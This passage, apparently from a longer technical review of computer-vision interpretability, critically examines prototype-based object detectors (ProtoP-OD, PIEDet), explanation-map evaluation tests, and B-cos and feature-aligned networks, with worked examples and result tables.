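*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) indicates how much this matters. It used explanations of DETR's detections as object outlines and compared them with the true outlines. The decoder's raw attention reached an average precision of 5.6, while a method that also tracked the mixing in the encoder reached 13.1. Explanations score higher on this test when they cover the whole object, but a detector might base a box on a few edge points, so a low score does not prove the attention map is wrong. ProtoP-OD also has a shorter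 encoder, which should mix less.

In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) set random groups of attention weights in trained detectors to zero. Zeroing half of those in DETR's encoder lowered a measure of box quality by 39 points and a measure of classification by 29. The effect was about half as large in Deformable DETR. The encoder is therefore important in both detectors, and in ProtoP-OD it comes after the readable stage. In Deformable DETR, zeroing weights in the decoder's attention to the image made the boxes worse but did not affect classification. If ProtoP-OD behaves the same way, the attention in a product map may explain a box's position better than its label.

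### Four scores for readability

Rath-Manakidis and colleagues propose four scores for their prototype maps. Lower is better for all of them. One is the alignment error, and the other three are:

- Exclusion error is the share of activation that does not belong to the strongest prototype at a location, averaged over the image. In the example with the head, torso and tie, it is 0.43 for softmax, 0.25 for sparsemax and 0 for argmax.
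- Perplexity measures how many prototypes an image uses. It is exp(−Σ p log p), where p is a prototype's average activation over the image. If ten prototypes each account for a tenth of the image, the perplexity is 10.
- The average number of active prototypes counts those with an activation above zero at each location.

| Version | Exclusion error (%) | Alignment error (%) | Perplexity | Active prototypes |
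|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 300 prototypes | 65.6 | 20.9 | 71.5 | 300 |
| Softmax, 150 prototypes | 63.7 | 20.7 | 51.0 | 150 |
| Sparsemax | 62.7 | 22.6 | 33.4 | 8.5 |
| Argmax | 0 | 27.9 | 22.6 | 1 |

The exclusion errors show that, with softmax, the coloured maps leave out about two thirds of what the transformer receives. The maps colour each location by its strongest prototype, which accounts for only 34% of the activation at an average location. Sparsemax reduces the number of active prototypes from 300 to between eight and nine, but raises the strongest prototype's share only to 37%.

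None of the scores involves human evaluation, and a detector can do well on them without being understandable. If one prototype won everywhere, the exclusion error would be 0 and the perplexity 1, but the map would be a single block of colour. A map that used one prototype per class for the entire object could have a very low alignment error while only repeating the class labels. The version with 150 prototypes has a mild form of this problem. Its maps are simpler and its perplexity is lower, but one of its "person" prototypes covers both torsos and background.

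*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that interpretability has no agreed, measurable definition and that researchers must rely on substitutes. Tests with users would be a better substitute here. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues suggest that their maps can help people take in an image faster and check detections, but did not test this. They could have asked people to find a prototype's pattern in a new image, as *DisParQ* later did.

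The reported alignment errors are also inconsistent. The sparsemax detector that produced some of the example maps has an alignment error of 47.3%, compared with 22.6% for the sparsemax version in the main experiments. Accuracy and the other three scores are almost the same for both, so a different way of calculating the error seems more likely than a worse detector. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

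### Whether the maps are faithful and sufficient

Rath-Manakidis and colleagues call their explanations faithful and causally relevant. They add that, with argmax, the maps can be a sufficient description of the information the detector keeps after the backbone.

This is true of the neck, because every detection depends on the activations. With argmax, a complete map lists one winning prototype per location, and anyone with the map and the transformer could compute the same boxes without seeing the photograph. One choice among 300 carries about 8.2 bits, so the description of a 1,200×800 photograph takes less than 4 kilobytes.

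But a description that works for the transformer may not be enough for a person. A person looking at the map can see which prototypes won and where, but not how the transformer turned that arrangement into a box with a confidence of 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that the stages before and after the neck remain opaque and that users have to experiment to learn how the transformer uses the prototypes.

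The claim of sufficiency is weaker for the softmax version, because the transformer can use small activations that no map displays. A similar problem in concept bottleneck models is known as leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the label that graded ("soft") concept values provide beyond what yes-or-no ("hard") values provide.

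In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this leakage with a classifier that predicts two concepts and then decides whether at least one is present. When they trained it mainly for the final answer, the exact value for concept 1 also revealed concept 2 and the answer. A person who read a value of 0.7 for concept 1 could not have known this. In ProtoP-OD, an activation of 0.02 for a "bicycle" prototype on a person's face could likewise carry information about the box's shape.

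Argmax closes this channel, but others remain. Since the person class has seven prototypes, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits at every location on a person without raising the alignment loss. The network might use this choice to distinguish heads from legs, as a reader would hope, or to encode something that has no name. One example prototype marks heads but also indicates which way the person is facing, through the position of the neck or back. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) similarly argues that, in classifiers, even yes-or-no concepts can pass on unintended information when some of them are irrelevant to the task.

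Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is not always harmful, because it can make up for concepts missing from the list, such as "scales" for recognising reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore recommends testing whether predictions respond correctly when a person corrects the concepts. If they do, the model is using its concepts as intended, even if they carry additional information. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues did not run this test on ProtoP-OD, but if the softmax version passed, it would be acceptable by this standard, and its 4.7-point advantage over argmax would be a reason to prefer it.

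### Missing removal tests, redundant prototypes and rare classes

A simple experiment would be to take a photograph of a man with a tie, set the activations of all "tie" prototypes to zero, and run the transformer again. If the maps mean what they appear to mean, the tie's box should disappear and the man's should stay. Removing the head prototype should affect the man's box in a way that a person could predict. The researchers propose such tests as future work. Without them, the maps show only which prototypes were active when the detector found the man, not which ones the detection depended on.

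Redundant prototypes would complicate the results, as overlapping parts probably did for Wu and Song. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues report that different prototypes sometimes respond to the same or neighbouring features, so removing one of two "head" prototypes may change nothing. A thorough test would remove prototypes both one at a time and in groups. Image classifiers can have the same problem. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) found that the original ProtoPNet's prototypes mostly repeat the same part of the object.

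Other prototypes are never used, especially with sparsemax. This may be because a prototype whose scores all start below sparsemax's threshold gets no training signal, so its scores stay there. Martins and Astudillo show that a small change to a score below the threshold doesn't affect the output. Softmax gives even the weakest prototype a small activation and therefore a small signal.

The detector may also mislabel a rare object that appears next to a common one, because it may represent the rare object with the common class's prototypes. The alignment loss probably contributes to this, because it averages over all detections and people are by far the most frequent objects in COCO. The problem can also depend on the objects' sizes. A person of 160×480 pixels covers about 300 grid locations, while a hair drier of 32×32 pixels in that person's hand covers four, all inside the person's box.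 The alignment losses for the two objects then pull these four locations towards different prototypes. A user may be able to spot the resulting error, because the map would show "person" colours on the hair drier.

### Later versions

The researchers' institute at Ruhr University Bochum (INI) lists one publication for the project, a 2025 version of the paper in a Springer volume. INI's project page, *Explainable Object Detection Using Prototypical Features*, says the approach may involve a slight loss of detection performance. "Slight" fairly describes the 2.0 points lost with softmax, but the argmax version, the only one whose maps can be complete, lost 6.7 points, a sixth of the baseline's score.

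No direct successor has removed that penalty. *PIEDet* (April 2026), a one-stage detector, also computes its detections with built-in class prototypes, but it has separate prototypes for several scales. ProtoP-OD's single feature map did not allow this.

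## A one-stage detector that classifies by matching class prototypes

ProtoP-OD's prototypes lowered its detector's accuracy, but *PIEDet* describes a detector that became more accurate when prototypes were added. A group at Shenzhen University first described it in April 2026 under the name HiProto. They started from a small version of the one-stage detector YOLOv8, with 11.2 million weights. They wanted it to work in darkness and haze, where edges and textures are faint, without a separate program to clean up the photograph first.

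### One prototype per class and scale

YOLOv8 detects objects on three grids, whose cells are 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. For an 800×800-pixel image, the grids have 100×100, 50×50 and 25×25 cells. On each grid, one branch of the detection head predicts classes and another predicts boxes.

PIEDet changes the class branch. On every grid, each class has one prototype, and the background has one more. ExDark, a set of photographs taken in low light, has 12 classes, which makes 13 prototypes per grid and 39 in total. To score a cell for a class, the branch scales the prototype p to length 1, multiplies it by the cell's features z, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

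a = z · p + b

S = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

If z · p is 3 for the class "car" and b is −1, then a = 2 and the cell's score for "car" is S = 0.88. ProtoPNet and CSPP measure distances, so a cell matches best when its features equal the prototype. In this detector, doubling all of a cell's features doubles z · p, so the score can keep rising as the features move further from the prototype.

To draw the explanation map for a class, the researchers enlarge the three grids of S to the size of the image, average them, and rescale the result so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A cup that scores 0.9 on the fine grid and 0.03 on the other two averages 0.32, which the rescaling may turn into 1. But the map for a class absent from the image also has a location with the value 1, so brightness doesn't indicate how confident the detector was.

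### Keeping the prototypes apart

If two classes had similar prototypes, one object would light up both of their maps. PIEDet discourages this with a loss on the whole set of prototypes. It stacks a grid's prototypes into a matrix and calculates the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the prototypes spread out in each independent direction. The loss is

Loss = Σ |σᵢ − 1|

The loss is zero only when every prototype has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. The prototypes (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have singular values of 1.26 and 0.63, so their loss is 0.26 + 0.37 = 0.63. Two identical prototypes of length 1 have singular values of 1.41 and 0, so their loss is 1.41.

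A second loss, the region-matching loss, aligns the features inside an object's region with the prototype of the object's class. It first removes whatever that prototype has in common with its rivals. With (1, 0) as the target and (0.6, 0.8) as the only rival, the calculation has three steps:

1. The inner product of the two prototypes is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.
2. Subtracting 0.6 times the rival from the target gives (1, 0) − (0.36, 0.48) = (0.64, −0.48).
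3. The inner product of this vector with the target is 0.64. Dividing by it gives the matching vector (1, −0.75).

The matching vector scores 1 on the target and 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 on the rival. The target prototype itself would score 0.6 on the rival.

This correction becomes sensitive to small feature errors when prototypes are very similar. For a rival at (0.96, 0.28), the matching vector is (1, −3.43), so an error of 0.1 in the second feature changes the score by 0.34. The singular-value loss prevents this by keeping the prototypes apart. When prototypes are exactly at right angles, each matching vector equals its prototype and the correction has no effect.

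### Matching objects to scales

The third component gives each grid its own range of object sizes. In an image 800 pixels high, a predicted box can extend 4 cells (32 pixels) on the fine grid, 8 cells (128 pixels) on the middle grid and the full height of the image on the coarse grid. Each grid's prototypes learn from objects of a matching size, so a bus that fills the picture does not train the fine grid's "bus" prototype.

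To check whether the grids specialise, the researchers ran the detector with one grid at a time. On RTTS, a set of hazy street photographs, the middle grid alone scored 48.5 on medium-sized objects, compared with 39.2 for the same grid of YOLOv8. The fine grid's score on medium-sized objects fell from 24.1 to 12.6, as expected if the middle grid detects them instead. But its score on small objects rose by less than one point on each of the three datasets tested.

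### Accuracy in darkness and haze

The table gives mAP at IoU 0.5. VOC2012-FOG consists of PASCAL VOC photographs with artificial haze so thick that only about a tenth of the original contrast remains at the centre of a typical image.

| Dataset | YOLOv8 | PIEDet |
|---|---|---|
| ExDark (low light) | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| RTTS (real haze) | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| VOC2012-FOG (artificial haze) | 58.9 | 63.7 |
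| VOC2012 (ordinary photographs) | 62.3 | 66.3 |

PIEDet is more accurate than its baseline on all four and no slower. In the first version of the paper, it processed 137 images per second, compared with 133 for YOLOv8.

The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers used one fixed random seed and reported one score per detector. RTTS has only 433 test images, so the 1.6-point difference could be due to chance. On the ordinary VOC2012 photographs, the first version of the paper gave 66.8 for YOLOv8 and 68.7 for the new detector, a gain of 1.9 points instead of the current 4.0. YOLOv8's score in that version was higher than PIEDet's current score.

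PIEDet's accuracy also depends on the size ranges. With ranges of 2 and 4 cells on the first two grids instead of 4 and 8, it scored 66.4 on ExDark, 74.5 on RTTS and 58.8 on VOC2012-FOG, no better than YOLOv8 on the two hazy datasets. The researchers chose the ranges by comparing such scores. They split the images only into training and test sets, so they probably chose the ranges using the test images, which would make the final scores somewhat too high.

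Some larger detectors with more training data do better on ExDark. In *EIVE*, a follow-up from the same group, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a COCO-trained Deformable DETR on ExDark and reached 74.8 at IoU 0.5. The original DETR, trained the same way, reached only 63.5.

### Which component produces the gain

The first version of the paper tested the components separately. It used a contrastive loss for the region loss, but the final scores were the same as in the current version.

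| Detector | ExDark | RTTS | VOC2012-FOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 64.4 | 74.4 | 58.9 |
| No added component | 62.0 | 74.6 | 51.6 |
| Region loss only | 64.5 | 75.4 | 60.6 |
| Singular-value loss only | 67.2 | 75.2 | 62.6 |
| Both losses | 67.8 | 75.4 | 63.3 |
| Both losses and scale-matched supervision | 69.1 | 76.0 | 63.7 |

The detector in the second row is presumably PIEDet with bare prototypes, because its scores differ from YOLOv8's. If so, prototypes alone lowered the detector's scores by 2.4 points on ExDark and 7.3 on VOC2012-FOG, and adding the training losses more than reversed the drop.

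Most of the improvement comes from the singular-value loss, which on its own added 5.2 points on ExDark and 11.0 on VOC2012-FOG. After that, the region loss added only 0.2 to 0.7 points and the scale-matched supervision another 0.4 to 1.3. The region loss is the component meant to make the maps focus on objects, so the part of the training most relevant to readability contributed little to the accuracy.

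Keeping the prototypes apart can't be the whole reason for the gain either. With a penalty on the cosine between each pair of prototypes in place of the singular-value loss, the detector scored 62.9 on ExDark and 54.7 on VOC2012-FOG, less than YOLOv8 on both. One difference is that the singular-value loss also keeps every prototype's length near 1, while the cosine penalty depends only on the angle between prototypes.

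This is some evidence that a constraint can raise accuracy on new images, especially with small datasets. ExDark has 5,896 training images, about a twentieth as many as COCO. But the constraint that helped applies to the angles and lengths of the class vectors, which a person cannot see on a map. The researchers could have applied the same loss to the class vectors of an ordinary YOLOv8 to test whether prototypes are needed.

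### How insertion, deletion and pointing tests work

The researchers evaluated the maps with three tests commonly used for saliency maps. Two of them come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which scored explanations of image classifiers by changing the image and running the network again.

In the deletion test, the evaluator erases the map's highest-ranked pixels first, plots the network's score against the share of the image erased, and measures the area under the curve. A lower area is better, because a good map ranks the decisive pixels highest and erasing them makes the score fall early. Suppose a detector's confidence starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the evaluator erases each quarter of the image. The area is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) = 0.21.

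The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. A larger area is better. If the confidence rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the area is 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.45) = 0.44.

A detector outputs many boxes, so the evaluator must also decide which of them to follow. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), which introduced D-RISE, compares the original detection with every new one and keeps the one with the highest match score. The score is the product of the boxes' IoU, the cosine similarity of their class probabilities and, if the detector outputs one, the new box's "objectness" score. For example, values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give a match score of about 0.68. Other papers, including *EIVE*, run the tests twice, once for the class confidence and once for the IoU with the true box.

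The insertion and deletion tests can rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that, for image classifiers, spread-out maps do better at insertion and sharp ones at deletion. It argues for deletion because the first steps stay close to a real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image unlike anything in the training data. In contrast, Xiang and colleagues' compact maps for detectors did well at insertion but sometimes lost at deletion. They suggest that broad maps have an advantage at deletion because the object and its surroundings are removed together. Small differences in either score are therefore hard to interpret.

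The simpler pointing test counts a hit if the map's highest value lies inside the true box or outline, and the score is the share of hits. A variant, energy pointing, measures how much of the map's total value lies inside. Neither test involves rerunning the detector, so neither measures faithfulness directly. For example, a map with a single dot at the centre of each predicted box would pass the pointing test almost every time, even though it wouldn't explain the detections.

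Pointing can even penalise a faithful map. The D-RISE paper trained a YOLOv3 detector on images with a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box. With the dot moved elsewhere, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in the background, and D-RISE's map correctly highlighted the dot. In real photographs, the detectors similarly relied on the area above a sink's box, where the tap usually is. A map that showed only the sink would score better at pointing but would omit part of the evidence.

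### PIEDet compared with ODAM and D-RISE

*PIEDet* compares its maps with those of several post-hoc methods, including ODAM, which uses gradients, and D-RISE, which hides random parts of the image. On RTTS, the results were:

| Method | Insertion, class (higher is better) | Deletion, class (lower is better) | Insertion, IoU (higher is better) | Pointing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.025 | 0.366 | 0.071 | 0.162 |
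| D-RISE | 0.066 | 0.278 | 0.105 | 0.373 |
| ODAM | 0.090 | 0.271 | 0.101 | 0.185 |
| PIEDet | 0.101 | 0.279 | 0.107 | 0.160 |

PIEDet's maps scored slightly better than the others at insertion and slightly worse than ODAM's and D-RISE's at deletion. At pointing, they scored less than half as high as D-RISE's and slightly below those of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. On ExDark, PIEDet scored 0.162 at insertion, compared with 0.191 for ODAM. By these tests, PIEDet's built-in maps were not clearly more faithful than post-hoc ones, even though PIEDet computes its classes from the values behind its maps.

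The low pointing score is surprising because the region loss trains the responses to stay on the objects. In the first version of the paper, 61% of the map's total value on RTTS lay inside boxes of the right class. Both results are possible if the maps are mostly on the objects but have a few very bright spots elsewhere, since the pointing score depends on a single location.

The researchers also tested explanations of a whole class in an image, whereas ODAM and D-RISE, the two post-hoc methods, were designed to explain one detected object at a time. In Zhao and Chan's tests on COCO, with one map per object, the pointing scores were 0.92 for ODAM and 0.83 for D-RISE. D-RISE had scored 0.97 in its developers' tests with YOLOv3. The datasets and detectors differ, but the drop to 0.18 and 0.37 in this comparison is so large that the class-level test probably accounts for part of it.

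PIEDet has a clearer advantage in speed and memory use. Its map only requires enlarging and averaging three grids that the detector has already computed. ODAM needs a backward pass through the network, which requires storing intermediate results, and on RTTS it used more than nine times as much memory as D-RISE. D-RISE uses less memory but runs the detector again for every mask, and it took more than eight times as long as ODAM. Xiang and colleagues measured about 0.2 seconds per object for ODAM and 43 seconds for D-RISE with Deformable DETR on ExDark. Both are too slow for a driver-assistance system, while PIEDet processes an image in about 7 milliseconds.

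The follow-up paper produces a separate map for each object at a similarly low cost, but it uses detection transformers and has no prototypes. *EIVE* takes the attention weights of the object query behind a detection and combines them over the decoder's six layers. Locations that all the layers attend to stand out most. With Deformable DETR on ExDark, the per-object results were:

| Method | Insertion, class | Deletion, class | Pointing | Seconds per object |
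|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.227 | 0.322 | 0.829 | 0.20 |
| D-RISE | 0.280 | 0.291 | 0.883 | 43.4 |
| EIVE | 0.313 | 0.307 | 0.997 | 0.08 |

D-RISE still has the best deletion score of the three. EIVE's near-perfect pointing score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a query gathers most of its information from around the box it predicts. Attention maps also have the weakness described for ProtoP-OD, because the encoder mixes information between locations before the queries attend to them.

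### What the prototypes add to an ordinary classification layer

The class branch of an ordinary YOLOv8 also ends with one vector of weights per class on each grid. It multiplies a cell's features by this vector, adds a constant and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. PIEDet computes its matching score with the same formula, except that it scales the vector to length 1. This restricts the network very little, because the features can grow instead.

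Every ordinary YOLOv8 therefore already contains the maps that PIEDet displays. The researchers drew them for the baseline too, and scored them in the first version of their paper. On RTTS, the share of a map's value inside boxes of the right class was 46.8% for YOLOv8 and 61.0% for PIEDet. On VOC2012-FOG, the shares were 64.1% and 65.8%. The average absolute cosine between class vectors on RTTS fell from 0.46 to 0.002. PIEDet's training concentrated the existing maps more on objects of the right class and made the class vectors more distinct, but every quantity a person can read in PIEDet was already present in its baseline.

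PIEDet's vectors are also harder to interpret than the word "prototype" suggests. ProtoPNet ties each prototype to a patch of a training photograph that a person can look at, but PIEDet's prototypes are only lists of numbers. PIEDet also has just one prototype per class on each grid, so its "car" map shows where the detector found evidence for a car but doesn't distinguish a wheel from a window. ProtoP-OD has several prototypes per class, which makes that distinction possible.

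Each map also covers a whole class, so a street with five pedestrians has one "person" map for all of them. Zhao and Chan tested how much this matters by asking people to identify which person in a crowd a map was meant to explain. Participants were right 94% of the time with ODAM's maps and 14% with Grad-CAM's, which highlight a whole class. An engineer who wants to know why PIEDet missed one pedestrian can look at the map near that person, but the map doesn't show which surrounding pixels influenced the score there.

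The box branch is still as hard to interpret as YOLOv8's. It predicts the position of each edge without using the prototypes, so if a box cuts off a pedestrian's legs, the "person" map doesn't show why.

Finally, the displayed map differs from what the region loss trains. The loss uses the matching vector, which is corrected to remove overlap with other classes, while the map uses the prototype itself. This difference should be small in practice because the prototypes are almost at right angles. A larger difference is that the map averages all three grids, while a detection gets its class score from one cell on one grid. A bright spot may therefore come partly from a grid that had no role in the detection.

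## Networks whose layers are built to align with their input

*B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced a kind of image classifier whose scores can all be traced exactly back to the pixels, unlike PIEDet's. The design changes the basic calculation in every layer instead of adding a readable stage near the end.

### A unit that depends on the angle

An ordinary linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. A B-cos unit scales its weight vector w to length 1, does the same calculation, and then multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between w and the input x:

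output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The designer chooses B. For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, and B = 2, two different weight vectors give:

| Weights | Linear unit | Cosine | B-cos unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The weights (1, 0) point in a different direction from the input, so the unit loses 40% of its output, while the unit with aligned weights loses none. With B = 3, the first unit's output would fall further, to 1.08. A B-cos unit's output can never exceed the length of its input, here 5, and it reaches that maximum only when its weights are perfectly aligned with the input. Unlike an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit cannot raise its output by making its weights larger.

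### One linear map for each image

For any given input, the cosine is a fixed number, so the first unit in the table acts like a linear unit with weights 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), and the second acts like one with weights (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose a unit in the next layer has the weights (0, 1) and receives the input (1.8, 5). The cosine between the two is 0.94, so the unit's output is 0.94 × 5 ≈ 4.70. Multiplying the two layers together gives a single set of weights for the original input (3, 4), which is 0.94 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.56, 0.75). With these weights, the 3 contributes 1.69 and the 4 contributes 3.01, which add up exactly to the output.

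The same multiplication works for any number of layers, so the whole network computes

scores = W(x) × x

W(x) is a table with one row per class and one column per input number. It changes from image to image, but for any one image it reproduces the scores exactly. The calculation also works for any unit inside the network. In a DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found units that responded to wheels, faces or eyes, and several that responded to watermarks, which a classifier can use as a shortcut if they appear in only some classes.

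The contributions add up to the score only if no layer adds a constant, known as a bias, so the designers remove all biases. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that biases in small networks sometimes accounted for most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes.

To make the rows of W(x) easy to draw, the network receives six numbers per pixel: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of them. The extra three numbers let black pixels, which would otherwise be (0, 0, 0), contribute to scores. They also make the direction of a pixel's weights correspond to a colour, so a row can be drawn as a colour picture. The pictures leave out pixels whose total contribution to the class is zero or negative.

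### Why the rows resemble objects

Ordinary networks that replace negative values with zero also reduce to a linear map for each image, apart from their biases. But *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that the map's weights do not generally align with the input and are hard to interpret when drawn as a picture.

Training aligns the units of a B-cos network with their inputs. The loss rewards a high score for the correct class, and each unit's output is limited by the length of its input, so the network can reach its highest possible score only if the units in every layer align with their inputs. Across many photographs of storks, the weights that achieve this match patterns storks have in common. The row for "stork" then looks like the stork in the photograph. A higher B penalizes poor alignment more, so training favors alignment more strongly.

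*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) disputes that new layers are necessary and reports meaningful alignment in ordinary pretrained networks. However, its method softens the backward calculation to approximate an average over similar inputs. The resulting picture may be easier to read, but it no longer explains one score exactly.

### Accuracy and localisation

In 2022, Böhle and colleagues converted four standard classifiers to use layers that align with their input, and trained them on ImageNet. VGG-11 gained 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, while DenseNet-121, ResNet-34 and InceptionNet lost 1.1, 1.6 and 1.9 points. Longer training closed the gap for DenseNet-121. The extra calculations made the networks up to 60% slower to train and run.

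The 2023 version brought back normalisation layers, without their biases, and extended the method to vision transformers. The researchers tested the explanations with a grid pointing game. They combined nine photographs of different classes into a 3×3 grid and measured what share of a class's positive contributions fell on the right photograph. A map that spread its values evenly would score 11%. They compared the explanations with those from Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up gradients as the image changes gradually from blank to complete.

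| Network | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, B-cos (%) | Localisation, B-cos map (%) | Localisation, Integrated Gradients on the ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4 | 69.0 | 85.6 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 91.3 | 27.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 93.4 | 24.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 23.1 |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.8 | 39.8 |
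| ViT-Large | 75.8 | 75.1 | 74.0 | 41.8 |

The two vision transformers (ViT) had only four photographs per grid, so an even map would score 25%.

The older convolutional networks lost at most two points of accuracy. ConvNeXt-Tiny lost five, which the researchers attribute partly to a training recipe that others had tuned for the ordinary version. The smallest transformer lost ten points and the largest less than one. Much of the drop in accuracy for convolutional networks may come from removing the biases. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained without them reached 73.5%, 2.4 points less than the B-cos version.

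B-cos explanations score much higher on localisation than the post-hoc method, Integrated Gradients, even when both explain the same B-cos network. Integrated Gradients scored 57.5% on the B-cos ResNet-50. But the grids contained only images that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence, and the test doesn't measure whether a map highlights the right part of an object.

Raising B improved localisation considerably, with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a B-cos network scored 93.5% with B = 1, 93.8% with B = 1.25, 93.2% with B = 2 and 92.4% with B = 2.5. Each unit in these networks passed on the larger of two B-cos outputs, so even the version with B = 1 was non-linear.

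Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted networks that were already trained. With B = 1, a B-cos unit is a linear unit with weights of length 1, so an ordinary network is a good starting point. The researchers set B to 2, removed the biases and continued training. The converted networks were about as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch and often more accurate, and they needed only a fraction of the training compute. The researchers also converted CLIP, a large network that matches images with text.

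### The feature-aligned CNN

A B-cos map requires a calculation back through all layers, but *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) presents a classifier whose feature maps can be read directly. Ordinary layers mix their input maps freely, so map 7 in one layer is usually unrelated to map 7 in the next. The classifier's design includes two changes that discourage this mixing.

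The first is a dampened skip connection. Layer L computes its maps X_L from those of the previous layer:

X_L = ReLU[(1 − 1/L) × X_(L−1) + (1/L) × tanh(F(X_(L−1)))]

F stands for the layer's convolutions, tanh limits their results to between −1 and 1, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In layer 12, the old map has weight 11/12 and the new result has weight 1/12. If we ignore ReLU and the steps that shrink the maps, each map is a running average of everything the layers have added so far.

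Farvardin and Chapman prove that, after rescaling, no value in their 24-layer network changes by more than 1/24 from one layer to the next. A map can still change meaning, because 24 small steps can add up to a complete change. In a photograph of a stork, the "stork" maps responded to the grass in early layers and to the bird from about layer 12.

The second change is to the classification head. With 600 maps in the last layer and 100 classes, each class has six maps, and its score is the average of all values in those six. The network then divides each score by the sum of the scores for all classes.

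### Why averaging the maps gives Grad-CAM

For a given class, averaging its six maps location by location produces the same picture as Grad-CAM, which weights each map by its effect on the class score and removes negative values. In this network, the score is a plain average, so all six maps of the class have the same positive weight and the other 594 have a weight of zero. The maps contain no negative values, so Grad-CAM's result differs from the average only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the picture.

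The proof therefore depends on the averaging head and on maps without negative values. It applies only to the last layer and to scores before the final division, which makes each class's share depend on the other classes' scores. For example, if "crate" scores 0.3, "trash can" 0.1 and all other classes together 0.1, the crate's share is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If the score for "trash can" rises to 0.3, the crate's share drops to 43%, although the crate's map hasn't changed.

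The maps also cannot show evidence against a class, which Farvardin and Chapman name as a limitation. One test erased part of each image according to the map, apparently starting with the least relevant pixels. The maps did worse than RISE and another method that also hides parts of the image when up to a fifth of the pixels were erased, and about as well as both when half were erased.

The accuracy figures, in percent, are:

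| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layers, ordinary connections and head | 92.97 | 75.07 | 76.98 |
| Dampened connections, ordinary head | 93.80 | 75.32 | 77.50 |
| Dampened connections, averaging head | 93.13 | 77.03 | 81.78 |
| ResNet-18, same simple training | 93.57 | 73.96 | 77.74 |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 94.89 | 77.31 | 83.44 |

The averaging head raised accuracy by 4.3 points on the ImageNet images. An ordinary head can have any weights for the maps, while this one has fixed weights, so the constraint seems to have improved results on new images. However, the averaging head also replaces the usual softmax with a division, so the gain may not come from the fixed weights alone. The readable network beat ResNet-18 on two of the three datasets when both had simple training, but trailed it on all three when ResNet-18 had its standard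 recipe.

Farvardin and Chapman tested only classification. As with MonoQPM, a detector would need a head that doesn't average over locations. With six maps per class, COCO's 80 classes would need 480 maps, and predicting boxes would still need a separate branch.

### B-cos layers in a detector

The only published detector with B-cos layers seems to be from a course project at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, *Interpreting Object Detection using B-cos*. Bravo and Alcibar-Zubillaga replaced all convolutional layers in the original YOLO with B-cos layers and trained the network on pictures of fruit. They show explanation maps for one banana and one orange. The project's web page calls the detector's performance competitive, but neither the page nor the report gives an mAP or a baseline.

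The project shows that such a detector can be built, but little else. The original YOLO ends in two fully connected layers, and the report doesn't mention converting them. If those layers kept their biases, the contributions in the maps do not add up to the detector's output. The students had limited computing power and trained the detector on a rented graphics processor that sometimes disconnected during experiments.

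Converting a pretrained detector, as Arya and colleagues did with classifiers, would need less computing power. It would probably work best for the class scores, which are much like a classifier's, while the box coordinates are more difficult.

### Why box coordinates are harder to explain

A higher class score means more evidence for the class, so training pushes the score up, which aligns the weights with the input. A box coordinate, however, has a correct value, and overshooting it is as bad as falling short. If the correct width of a box were 1.8 in some unit, then in the example with the input (3, 4), the weights (1, 0) would give the right answer even though they are poorly aligned and ignore the second input. Training would not change them, and nothing would make the row of W(x) for the width look like the object.

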